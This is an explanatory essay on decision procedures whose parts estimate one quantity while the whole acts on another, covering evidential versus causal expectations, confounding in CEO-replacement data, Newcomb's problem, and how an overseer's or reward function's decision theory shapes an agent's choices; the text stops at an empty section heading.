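# Decision procedures whose parts estimate one thing while the whole controls another

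## What is the difference between what a part estimates and what the whole controls?

A composite procedure is a decision procedure whose parts estimate, score, vote or act separately. Examples include committees, firms in which advisers forecast and directors decide, and teams of AI models in which one model proposes an action and another checks it. Decision theory usually starts from a single agent who forms estimates and then acts on them. When different parts estimate and act, an honest and accurate estimate can still lead to a bad choice, because the two parts may be working with different quantities. Little existing theory covers this problem. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit discusses agents composed of other agents, such as corporations and states, and thinks that a good mathematical formalism for them is still missing. The available tools come from causal inference and a long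 philosophical debate about rational choice.

### A board and its adviser

Suppose a board of directors asks an adviser how the company will do if it replaces its chief executive. The adviser reports how companies did when their boards replaced theirs. PwC's *Today's CEOs* (2026) gives this kind of answer for the large US companies in the S&P 500 index. These companies trailed the average shareholder return by 12.09 percentage points in the two years before they appointed their current chief executives, and by 5.2 points in the two years afterwards.

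The board needs to compare how its own company would do under a new chief executive with how it would do under the old one, and those figures don't provide that comparison. A director could take them as evidence against a change, because companies that change their chief executive still lag afterwards, or as evidence for one, because the gap shrank by about seven points.

The pessimistic reading is wrong because companies that replace their chief executives already differ from the rest. According to *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, a forced departure becomes about 50% more likely when the industry part of a firm's performance falls from its 75th to its 25th percentile. An industry slump is hardly one chief executive's fault, and it depresses results whoever is in charge. The slump is a common cause, meaning that it influences both the board's decision and the company's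 results. PwC partly acknowledges this problem. Technology, media and telecommunications companies went from 9.9 points behind their sector to 25.1 points behind after the change, and PwC suggests that turnover there may be a sign of more serious operating problems.

The optimistic reading has a different weakness, regression to the mean. Boards tend to act after an unusually bad stretch, and a less bad one tends to follow whatever the board does. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2002) found the same pattern in accounting data, where performance relative to other firms worsened before a change of chief executive and improved after it. But *CEO Replacement in Turnaround Situations* (Chen and Hambrick, 2010) describes earlier studies in which such gains disappeared once the researchers controlled for prior performance. In its own sample of 223 established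 US companies that had swung from healthy profits to a loss, 98 replaced the chief executive in that year or the next. Replacement in itself had no effect on return on equity or market valuation two to four years later.

### Two expectations

U is utility, a number for how good the result is. For the board, it can be profit. The adviser estimated the evidential expectation, E[U | a], which is the expected utility after learning that someone takes action a. The causal expectation, E[U | do(a)], is the expected utility if something outside imposes action a without changing what normally leads to it.

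*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) defines "do" as surgery on a model that has one equation per variable, giving the variable's value in terms of its causes. The surgery replaces the equation for the variable acted upon with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. The paper's example is a garden sprinkler that tends to run in dry seasons. Someone who sees it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who turns it on can't infer either from the fact that it is running.

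The model of the board's decision is a diagram with three nodes: Trouble, Replacement and Profit. An arrow runs from Trouble to Replacement, because troubled companies dismiss more chief executives, and another runs from Trouble to Profit. The arrow from Replacement to Profit is the effect the board cares about. We compute the evidential expectation with all the arrows in place, so news of a replacement makes trouble more likely, which lowers the forecast of profit. We compute the causal expectation by erasing the arrow from Trouble to Replacement, setting Replacement to "yes", and keeping the probability of trouble where it was.

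The two can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Of 100 companies, 20 are in trouble. Boards of troubled companies replace the chief executive 60% of the time, and other boards do so 10% of the time. A troubled company earns nothing under the old chief executive and $1 million under a new one. A sound company earns $10 million under the old one and $11 million under a new one. Replacement therefore adds $1 million at every company.

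- Twelve troubled and eight sound companies replace, and they earn $5 million on average. Eight troubled and 72 sound companies keep their chief executive, and they earn $9 million on average. Those are the evidential expectations.
- If something imposed replacement on all 100, the average would be $9 million. If something prevented it everywhere, the average would be $8 million. Those are the causal expectations.

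The causal optimum is the action with the highest causal expectation given the information available to the procedure. Here, that means replacing the chief executive. A board that chooses the action with the higher of the adviser's two numbers keeps the chief executive and forgoes $1 million, even though the adviser was honest and made no arithmetic mistakes.

Evidential expectations also change when boards change how often they replace chief executives. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) reports that the succession rate among the better-performing three quarters of the S&P 500 rose from 7% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, close to the 14% in the bottom quarter. If the rate at the sound companies in the invented example rose from 10% to 20%, the adviser's figure for replacement would rise from $5 million to about $6.7 million, although a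 new chief executive would be worth the same as before.

Something close to do(replace) occasionally happens in the real world. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, collected 449 deaths of chief executives in office at listed US companies between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. Boards don't choose sudden deaths, so the arrow from Trouble to Replacement is mostly gone. Sudden deaths caused no significant change in average operating performance, with return on assets falling by 0.1% and profit margins by 0.5%. But the average hides large differences between companies. In a tenth of the sudden deaths, the share price fell by at least 13% in the days around the news, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Prices tended to fall when the dead chief executive was young and to rise when he or she was old.

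This is good evidence that the average causal effect is small, but a death is an imperfect stand-in for a dismissal. It can happen at companies whose directors had no thought of a change, and it leaves no time to plan one. For a particular board, the spread of effects matters more than the average. Chen and Hambrick likewise found that replacing a chief executive helped when the executive's record was weak and did harm when it was strong. The causal optimum therefore depends on the information the procedure has about its own chief executive, so a causal average over all companies can also be a poor guide.

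### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers know the two expectations from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* covers the puzzle's history. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was "one box" or left it empty if the forecast was "both". Suppose the forecast is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

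Given that the agent takes one box, the million is 90% likely to be there, so the evidential expectation is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Given that the agent takes both, the million is only 10% likely to be there, so the expectation is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

For the causal expectations, let p be the agent's probability that the million is already inside. Imposing a choice from outside does not change the earlier forecast, so p is the same for both choices. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

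| Choice | Million inside | Opaque box empty | Evidential expectation | Causal expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses by evidential expectation and so takes one box, while an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses by causal expectation and so takes both. Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the distinction in these terms in 1978.

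The agent's disposition at the time of the forecast is a common cause of the choice and the contents of the box, just as trouble was a common cause of the dismissal and the poor profit in the board's diagram. EDT may seem to imply that the board should keep its chief executive to avoid the bad news. *Causation and Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2021) draws a similar conclusion, that choosing by ordinary conditional probabilities would have patients avoid doctors to make serious illness less likely.

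The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* sets out the evidentialists' answer to this. A patient already feels the symptoms, and these screen off the visit to the doctor from the illness. Once the patient knows of the symptoms, the visit is no further evidence of illness. Vassend (2022) describes this from the causalist side in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, saying that sophisticated EDT in effect holds the common causes fixed and so copies CDT. A board that knows its company is in trouble is in the same position as the patient. In the invented example, both theories then compare $1 million with nothing and recommend replacement.

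A composite procedure can lose this protection. The directors know about the trouble, but the adviser, who has only a table of other companies, may not. The adviser then gives the board an evidential expectation based on the adviser's own evidence, and a board that acts on it does badly by the standards of both EDT and CDT. So most of the errors that can arise between an adviser and a board don't depend on which theory is right about Newcomb's problem.

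### Why the causal optimum is the benchmark

We still need a benchmark for cases where the theories disagree, and the causal optimum is the better one for judging an action because it compares options by what taking them would change. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that a friend who had looked into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. The agent can therefore follow her advice without hearing it.

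EDT can also recommend paying to avoid information, which is a drawback in a procedure where some parts exist to inform others. Suppose the predictor will open the opaque box before the choice unless the agent pays $100,000. An evidentialist who sees the contents will take both boxes. If the predictor foresees this, letting it open the box has an expected value of $101,000, while paying and then taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $800,000, so EDT recommends paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Nielsen (2024) with a proof that only CDT respects the value of information.

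A further reason applies to composite procedures in particular. Schwarz describes a suggestion by Meek and Glymour that the two camps could share one formula, and that they disagree only over whether an act counts as an intervention, or do(a). A board that simply follows its adviser's number comes close to intervening, because its decision now depends on the number instead of the trouble. The correlation in the adviser's table came from boards whose decisions still depended on the trouble.

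The evidentialist's objection is hard to answer. If many agents face the boxes, those who take one leave with $900,000 on average and those who take both leave with $101,000. Everyone knew this beforehand and money was their only aim, so a benchmark on which the poorer group chose well measures something other than success.

Causalists reply that the two groups had different options. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket would not make anyone rich. Similarly, most one-boxers faced a full box and most two-boxers an empty one. This explains the difference in wealth but does not quite remove the discomfort. Causalists do concede that, before the forecast, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box. This matters more for a firm or a piece of software than for a person, since firms and software are designed. A designer who acts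 before the forecast influences it, so installing a one-boxing procedure has a causal expectation of $900,000, against $101,000 for a two-boxing procedure. The theories therefore agree on which design to choose but disagree about the act once the money is in place, where the benchmark is still a choice that an evidentialist can reject. Horwich (2022), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support CDT while examples due to Arif Ahmed support EDT.

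### Three faults that look alike

Bad advice looks much the same to a board whatever produced it. An adviser may shade a forecast out of self-interest, hoping for a fee from the search for a successor, or may have poor information after seeing six companies instead of six hundred. Economists have studied both faults at length. In Khurana, Rhodes-Kropf and Yim's model of the decision to dismiss or retain a chief executive, for instance, weak governance has two opposing effects. It protects inferior chief executives from dismissal, but it also insulates the board from biased or uninformed shareholders.

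The adviser in the invented example had neither fault, since the $5 million and $9 million were correct averages over every company and the adviser had nothing to gain. The fault was a conditioning mismatch, in which a part estimates a quantity given one event and the procedure uses that estimate to choose something else. The adviser estimated profit given that a board had decided to replace, but the directors used the figure to decide whether to replace.

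Better incentives correct a shaded forecast and a larger sample corrects a noisy one, but neither corrects a conditioning mismatch. A larger sample may even worsen the problem by making the board more confident in the wrong quantity. Interests and information still matter, though. Knowing that the company was in trouble would have closed the gap in the example. And an adviser paid for accurately forecasting what follows the board's decisions has a financial reason to keep reporting the evidential expectation, even after noticing that the board needs the causal one.

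## When does an adviser's conditional estimate equal the effect of acting on it?

An evidential expectation sometimes correctly predicts the result of acting on it. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a drug, so the average result among treated patients is also the average doctors should expect if they give everyone the drug. An adviser who works from records of ordinary decisions can't assume the two are equal, but a short derivation gives the size of any error.

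### The gap formula

Let s be the state of the common cause, such as good or bad times for business, and suppose that nothing else influences both the action and the result. News of action a changes the probability of each state, so the evidential expectation is

E[U | a] = Σ P(s | a) · E[U | a, s]

where Σ means a sum over all the states. Imposing the action leaves each state as likely as it was, so the causal expectation is

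E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(s) · E[U | do(a), s]

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive this "adjustment formula" from two things that an intervention does not disturb: how often each state occurs, and how the result responds to the state and the action. Within a single state there is no common cause left to mislead anyone, so E[U | a, s] equals E[U | do(a), s]. Subtracting the causal expectation from the evidential one gives the gap:

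E[U | a] − E[U | do(a)] = Σ (P(s | a) − P(s)) · E[U | do(a), s]

Suppose times are equally likely to be good or bad, and a company earns 1 in good times and 0.5 in bad times. A project, such as a lavish office refit, costs 0.1 in either case and brings in nothing. The director approves it with probability 0.8 in good times, when money is plentiful, and 0.2 in bad times. The adviser doesn't know whether times are good or bad but has accurate records of past decisions.

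80% of approvals and 20% of rejections happen in good times. The adviser's estimate is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 with approval and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 without it. The causal expectations are 0.65 with approval and 0.75 without it. The project looks 0.2 better than doing nothing but is actually 0.1 worse.

For approval, the gap is (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.9 + (0.2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.15. For rejection it is −0.15, so the comparison between the two is off by 0.3. When the common cause has two states and matters equally under both options, this error equals the difference the state makes to the outcome multiplied by the difference in how common the state is in the two groups, which here is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?* uses this shortcut to check how well its results would hold up if there were an unmeasured influence.

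If the director now trusts the adviser and approves every time, approval no longer indicates whether times are good. Average earnings fall from 0.70 under the director's old habits to 0.65. The forecast of 0.8 is therefore wrong, even though it fitted the records perfectly.

### When the gap disappears

Each term in the formula multiplies a change in probability by an expected result, so the gap is zero if approval doesn't change the probability of any state, as when approval is randomised. The gap is also zero if the state makes no difference to the expected result, because the changes in probability add up to zero.

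The terms can also cancel, but only if there are at least three states. Suppose booms, ordinary years and slumps are equally likely and worth 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The director approves 80% of the time in booms, out of exuberance, and 80% of the time in slumps, out of desperation, but only 20% of the time in ordinary years. Conditioning on approval then raises the probabilities of a boom and a slump by the same amount, so the expected value of the state stays at 0.75. An adviser would be unwise to rely on this, because the terms no longer cancel if directors become even slightly less likely to approve in slumps.

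The most useful condition is that, given what the adviser knows, the choice doesn't depend on the state. The choice may still depend on the state overall. An adviser who knows that times are good compares 0.9 with 1, and one who knows that they are bad compares 0.4 with 0.5, so both see the harm of 0.1. *Principles of confounder selection* defines the statistical version of this condition. Among cases that look alike on the known facts, the outcomes where someone took the action must be representative of what would have happened if everyone had taken it.

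The back-door criterion is a test for whether a set of known facts is enough to make the conditional estimate equal the effect of acting. A back-door path connects the action to the result but begins with an arrow pointing into the action, as in Approval ← Times → Earnings. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains that these paths carry spurious association, while paths that follow the arrows from the action to the result carry its effect. The known facts pass the test if they block every back-door path and none of them is a consequence of the action.

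Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are merged, shows what passing the test achieves. In an example that Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use, 93% of men recover with a drug and 87% without it, compared with 73% and 69% of women. In the whole sample, about 78% recover with the drug and 83% without it, because most of those who took it were women, who recover less often either way. Weighting the rates for men and women by their shares of the whole sample gives 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without.

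Excluding consequences of the action matters because an adviser can also control for too much. If a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with the same blood pressure after treatment leaves out part of the drug's effect.

Learning a fact from before the decision can make an adviser's conditional estimate differ from the effect of acting on that estimate, even if the two were equal before. Suppose enthusiastic directors approve more projects, weak sales reduce earnings, and enthusiasm is unrelated to sales. Someone writes a memo if the director is enthusiastic or sales are weak. An adviser who knows only that the memo exists will take a rejection as a sign that the director wasn't enthusiastic, and hence that sales are weak. Approval now looks good for earnings, although it was unrelated to sales before the adviser learned of the memo.

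Often the adviser can't observe the common cause. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) gives a simple example in which an unobserved variable U influences both the action and the outcome. Because U is unobserved, nobody can condition on it to block the path it creates between them.

Sharing everything the director knows today may not be enough either, because the director may learn more before deciding. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes bettors who agree on all the facts about an election and a possible nuclear attack. Electing either candidate would leave the chance of an attack at 2/7, but the chance conditional on one candidate winning is 1/3, and conditional on the other winning it is 1/4. These differ because a hostile foreign ruler may fall from power before the vote, which would affect both the result and the chance of an attack.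 The same problem occurs in decision markets, where it is called decision selection bias.

### Wrong levels and wrong rankings

A wrong estimate can still lead to the right choice. Suppose the director approves the project with probability q in good times and 1 − q in bad times. The project's apparent advantage is then 0.5 × (2q − 1) − 0.1 = q − 0.6.

| Approval probability in good times (q) | Estimate with approval | Estimate without approval | Apparent advantage |
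| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.900 | −0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.750 | −0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.725 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.600 | +0.20 |

Only the row for q = 0.5 has the correct levels. At 0.55, the project looks half as harmful as it is, but the adviser still ranks rejection first, so the director loses nothing by following the advice. The ranking flips once q passes 0.6. At 0.2, where the director mostly uses projects to counter slumps, the harm looks four times its actual size. This error doesn't change the ranking for this project, but it would make a useful project that added 0.2 look harmful, just as replacing the chief executive did in the invented example with the board.

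An adviser who is too optimistic about both options by the same amount doesn't change the choice. A common cause that matters equally under both options is worse, because the two gaps must average to zero when weighted by how often the director takes each option. If one option looks too good, the other looks too bad. (Picking the highest of several noisy estimates also tends to overstate the winner, a problem known as the optimiser's curse, but that happens without any common cause.)

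Some researchers argue that biased estimates can guide decisions better than unbiased ones. According to *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), a good decision generally requires knowing only whether an effect is above or below some threshold, so correcting for confounding may make decisions worse. Records of ordinary decisions are cheap and plentiful, and a large biased sample can put more effects on the right side of the threshold than a small experiment can.

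*The Amenability Framework* (2025) covers a related task, ranking people by how much a treatment would help them. If the bias grows with the size of the effect, it widens the gaps between people's estimates and makes the ranking more accurate. Bias that shrinks as the effect grows can narrow those gaps or reverse the ranking.

Suppose two projects would actually add 0.3 and 0.1. If a common cause inflates the estimates to 0.5 and 0.15, the difference between them grows, and a noisy sample is less likely to put them in the wrong order. If it inflates only the weaker project's estimate, to 0.4, the order reverses. So the argument works for an adviser who knows which project the bias favors, and that requires some knowledge of the common cause. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best project is worth doing.

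### Recommended, approved or carried out

So far we have treated approving a project and carrying it out as the same thing. In a composite procedure they are often different, and an adviser's "if we do the project" could refer to recommending the project, approving it or completing it.

Suppose there are 100 recommended projects like the one above, 50 in good times and 50 in bad. The adviser doesn't know whether times are good or bad, and projects without a recommendation never go ahead. The director follows the advice 70% of the time, approving 45 projects in good times and 25 in bad times. Staff carry out all 45 approved projects in good times but only 5 of the 25 in bad times, because the money runs out before work starts on the other 20. A project that doesn't go ahead costs nothing.

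| Event | Average earnings if it happens | Average earnings if it doesn't | Apparent effect | Effect of imposing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone recommends the project | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| The director approves it | 0.75 | 0.58 | +0.17 | −0.06 |
| Staff carry it out | 0.85 | 0.55 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

The rows for approval and completion compare projects within the 100. Each step lets through a larger share of the projects from good times, so the estimates become more optimistic while the actual harm grows.

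The estimate conditional on a recommendation is correct only because the recommender didn't know what the times were like. It also measures the effect of recommending a project, which is half the effect of carrying it out because only half of recommended projects go ahead. A director who used it to decide whether to approve a project would choose correctly but slightly underestimate the harm.

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients in a trial don't take their medication. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* lists this non-compliance as a source of bias. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell add that how an action comes about can itself matter. Being assigned a drug may affect recovery differently from being forced to take it against one's religious objections. Similarly, a project that head office forces on a reluctant director may go worse than one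 the director chose, and a model that treats the two as the same action won't capture this difference.

### The tickle defence

In the 1980s, the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey defended EDT with an argument similar to the answer about the patient's symptoms. In a common fictional example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a craving, or "tickle", for cigarettes. The tickle corresponds to the symptoms. Vassend points out that the tickle lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so conditioning on it has the same effect as conditioning on the gene. In Pearl's terms, conditioning on the tickle blocks the back-door path.

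Eells argued that a rational agent always has something like a tickle available, because a common cause can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. A full description of these, the "metatickle" T, therefore screens off the action from the common cause. Khan (2023) sets out the steps in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Given T, the common cause C makes no difference to the probability of the action A and, since probabilistic independence is symmetric, A makes no difference to the probability of C. So P(S | A & T) = P(S | T) for any state S that depends on A only through C, and EDT recommends the same action as CDT. Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without appealing to common causes, by having agents choose on the beliefs and desires they hold at the end of deliberation.

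The director could do the same. Suppose the director has an 80% chance of feeling confident in good times and a 20% chance in bad times, and approves when confident and rejects otherwise, apart from very rare slips. A director who notices feeling confident gives good times a probability of 0.8 when considering either approval or rejection. The estimates are then 0.8 with approval and 0.9 without. The director still doesn't know whether times are good, but the difference between the estimates now equals the harm the project would do.

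Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation gets an agent this far. In his model, an agent facing Newcomb's boxes keeps shifting probability towards whichever act looks better, and its choice stops being evidence about the million only as it becomes certain what it will do. Taking one box looks better as long as the million is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier if the agent takes one box than if it takes both, since $1,000 is 0.1% of $1,000,000. An undecided agent therefore drifts towards one box, which weakens the correlation, and deliberation stops when the two acts look equally good. At that point the agent is nearly, but not completely, sure that it will take one box.

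Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks that this agent stops too early. While its acts still carry evidence about the boxes, the agent may learn more by reflecting further. His reconstruction therefore separates two processes. The agent still moves towards the act that looks better, while the probabilities of the million given one box and given both boxes move towards each other, however undecided the agent is. An agent may lean towards one box at first, but once the difference between these probabilities falls below 0.1 percentage points, taking both looks better, and the agent becomes certain of taking both. This result holds for a wide range of models because it doesn't depend on the exact speed of either process.

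Khan shows that the reconciliation doesn't extend to every problem. In Death in Damascus, Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts her reliably, will probably be waiting wherever she goes. Survival adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. On one sophisticated version of CDT, she should flee with probability 0.474. Khan adds a plausible rule to Huttegger's model that moves the two conditional probabilities to their midpoint. If Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.01 given that she stays and 0.99 given that she flees, both become 0.5, and she stays with probability 1. Her deliberation would have to follow one very specific route to reach 0.474.

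Screening off makes the same probabilities apply to both options, but it doesn't guarantee that those probabilities are correct. Using the same probabilities for both is enough to identify the better option with Newcomb's boxes and with the director's project, because one option is better in every state. If the project paid off only in good times, the director would also need a sound estimate of how likely good times are.

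### Motives in one part, estimates in another

David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, but objected that decision theory should also serve agents who don't fully know their own beliefs and desires. Huttegger replies that we should compare the two theories at their best, and that CDT also makes demands that real agents can't always meet. He concedes that his reconciliation can fail when hidden factors influence the choice, leaving an agent "of two minds". His reply is reasonable in a debate about ideal agents, but it is much less useful to a firm in which one party has the motive and another makes the estimate.

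*Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes a robot with this division. One module holds the robot's picture of the world, and another combines that picture with the robot's goals to choose an action. The first module has no access to the goals or to the second module's workings. Half the robots like smoking and gain 10 from it, while the rest dislike it and lose 1. A hunter destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and each destroyed robot loses 100. Robots that dislike smoking smoke only through rare random errors.

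Smoking can't bring the hunter closer, so the robots that like it should smoke. But each robot's world module treats smoking as evidence of being a target. If the robots follow EDT, those that like smoking do it only 1.5 times as often as the others do by accident. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's estimated chance of destruction from 50% to 60%, an expected loss of 10, which equals the pleasure of smoking. These robots almost always give up that pleasure and are no safer for it.

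A commenter on the post replied that CDT can go wrong in such a robot too. Suppose robots that like smoking gain 10 from it if the hunter then destroys them but lose 90 if the hunter doesn't, and other robots never want to smoke. A robot that likes smoking is certain to be destroyed, so it should smoke. But its world module gives destruction a probability of only 50%, so under CDT the expected value of smoking is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, and the robot abstains. Another commenter argued that CDT's answer was right given the module's information. The first commenter's diagnosis, which seems right to me and doesn't depend on either side's terms, is that the robot multiplies probabilities that ignore its goals by utilities that depend on them.

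That is a conditioning mismatch inside a single machine, and the director and the adviser can produce the same mismatch between them. The director knows about the confidence but uses the adviser's figures of 0.8 and 0.6, which don't take it into account. If the director tells the adviser about the confidence before asking for a forecast, the adviser can answer with 0.8 and 0.9.

The report has to be very accurate, though. If it correctly describes the director's confidence only nine times out of ten, approval still reveals that confidence almost perfectly, so the adviser's estimates given each decision stay at 0.8 and 0.6, and the project looks as attractive as before. It is more robust for the adviser to give separate figures for good times (0.9 with the project, 1 without) and bad times (0.4 and 0.5). The adviser then doesn't need to know the director's motives, but does need to know that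 the state of the times is the common cause and to have records of it.

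## When an overseer scores an agent, whose decision theory governs the result?

An overseer scores an agent's choice after the agent makes it, whereas an adviser gives an estimate beforehand. The agent picks the action it expects to score best. A manager who sets bonuses is an overseer, and so is the reward function in reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI systems by scoring what they do.

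The overseer estimates how well things have turned out, the agent estimates what score the overseer will give, and each may use the evidential or the causal expectation. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, worked out whose theory governs the result when they use different ones. If the overseer judges by observed results, the agent's theory governs, and if it judges by the action alone, the overseer's theory does.

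### The model

The agent takes an action a, which may affect the world. Something in the world's past may also have influenced the action, as the agent's disposition does in Newcomb's problem. The overseer sees the action and perhaps makes an observation o of part of the world. It knows everything the agent knows, and it may have private information k about how to calculate the score, such as human values that nobody has managed to express in the agent's program.

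The overseer then gives the agent a reward R equal to the overseer's estimate of utility U. Since U depends only on the state of the world, the overseer never rewards an action for its own sake. An evidential overseer sets R to E[U | a, o, k], and a causal overseer sets it to E[U | do(a), o, k]. An evidential agent chooses the action that maximizes E[R | a], and a causal agent chooses the action that maximizes E[R | do(a)].

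Oesterheld proves results for two extreme cases. In the first, the overseer judges by outcomes, and its observation is so informative that knowing the action adds nothing. Both of its formulas then reduce to E[U | o, k]. In the second, the overseer judges by the action alone because its observation adds no further information, so the score is E[U | a, k] or E[U | do(a), k]. The second case arises, for example, when an agent's choices correlate with those of other agents too far away for the overseer to observe.

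### The eight derivations

Two kinds of agent, two kinds of overseer and two extreme cases make eight combinations. The proofs rely on the law of total expectation, which implies that nobody can expect new evidence to move an estimate in a particular direction. In the earlier example, the company without its project expects to earn 0.75. Someone about to learn whether times are good or bad will soon expect either 1 or 0.5, and the average of those is still 0.75. In symbols,

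E[ E[U | a, O, K] | a ] = E[U | a]

where the capitals O and K show that the agent doesn't yet know what the overseer will learn. The law also holds with do(a) in place of a throughout, because imposing an action produces an ordinary probability distribution too.

When the overseer judges by results, the derivations are as follows.

- Evidential agent, evidential overseer: the agent expects a reward of E[ E[U | a, O, K] | a ], which the law reduces to E[U | a].
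- Evidential agent, causal overseer: the overseer pays E[U | do(a), O, K]. The results settle the estimate, so this equals E[U | a, O, K], and the agent again maximises E[U | a].
- Causal agent, evidential overseer: the agent weights the possible payments by their probabilities given do(a). We can replace each payment with its causal counterpart, since the two are equal, and the law gives E[U | do(a)].
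- Causal agent, causal overseer: the law gives E[U | do(a)] directly.

When the overseer judges by the action alone, they go differently.

- Evidential agent, evidential overseer: the law reduces E[ E[U | a, K] | a ] to E[U | a].
- Evidential agent, causal overseer: the agent averages the payments E[U | do(a), K] using the probabilities of K given a. The private information is independent of the action, so these equal its probabilities given do(a), and the law gives E[U | do(a)].
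- Causal agent, either overseer (two combinations): no back-door path connects the action to the reward, because the overseer uses nothing from the world that could share a cause with the action. So E[R | do(a)] equals E[R | a], and the causal agent behaves exactly like the evidential one. It maximises E[U | a] under an evidential overseer and E[U | do(a)] under a causal one.

### Newcomb's problem with an overseer

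Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and the overseer values each dollar equally. If the overseer sees how much money the agent gets, it gives a score equal to that amount. For example, an agent that takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000 scores 1,001,000 under either kind of overseer. The agent therefore faces the original problem with scores in place of dollars, so an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

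Now suppose someone secretly spends the money on things the overseer values, so the overseer sees only the choice. An evidential overseer scores one box at 900,000 and both at 101,000. Even a causal agent takes one box, because that causes the higher score. A causal overseer that thinks the million is 50% likely to be there scores one box at 500,000 and both at 501,000. Even an evidential agent takes both, because taking one box is no longer evidence of a higher score.

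| Agent | Overseer | Choice if the overseer sees the money | Choice if the overseer sees only the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Both boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Both boxes | One box |
| Causal | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The middle two rows are the ones that matter, since an agent and an overseer with the same theory simply follow it.

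### The causal overseer's dilemma

Causalists and evidentialists agree about what to believe after the choice. A causalist who takes both boxes expects to find only $1,000, and a causal overseer that learns of this choice without seeing the money should expect the same. Its most accurate scores are therefore 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. If it gives those scores as rewards, the agent learns to choose evidentially, which the overseer thinks is a mistake.

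The overseer can avoid this only by giving scores it knows are inaccurate. Scores of 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both make taking both look better. But comparing those scores with the money actually in the boxes would show that, on average, they understate the value of taking one box by $400,000 and overstate the value of taking both by the same amount.

Oesterheld suggests that an overseer might accept the inaccuracy, because getting the agent to choose correctly is arguably its main purpose. For that reason, "causal overseer" in the theorem means one that rewards the agent with the causal expectation, even though a causalist might prefer to report the evidential one. The dilemma arises because the overseer must use one number both to record how well things went and to guide the agent's choices. An overseer that sees the money avoids this dilemma but cannot control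 which theory the agent follows.

### Between the extremes

Most real overseers learn something from both the action and the results. Oesterheld leaves these mixed cases open, but some are easy to solve. Suppose the overseer inspects the money at random with probability s and otherwise sees only the choice. The agent then maximises s times the expected value under its own theory plus (1 − s) times the expected value under the overseer's theory.

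For an evidential agent under a causal overseer, taking one box is worth $799,000 more than taking both if the overseer looks and $1,000 less if it doesn't. The agent therefore takes one box whenever s, the probability that the overseer looks, is above 1/800. For a causal agent under an evidential overseer, taking one box is worth $1,000 less if the overseer looks and $799,000 more if it doesn't, so the agent takes one box whenever s is below 799/800. Both agents take one box for nearly every value of s because the two choices differ by $799,000 in evidential expected value and by only $1,000 in causal expected value. If the transparent box held $400,000 instead of $1,000, both thresholds would be one half.

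An overseer's decision theory can still determine what the agent does when the overseer sees the results imperfectly. Suppose an evidential overseer gets a signal that is right 90% of the time about whether the opaque box is full. After a "full" signal, the overseer scores taking one box at about 988,000 and taking both at 501,000. After an "empty" signal, the scores are 500,000 and about 13,000. One box scores about 487,000 more either way, so a causal agent takes it. The signal would have to be about 99.99% accurate before a causal agent took both boxes. A manager who judges by good but imperfect indicators may therefore be closer to judging by the action alone than it seems.

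### What the theorem assumes

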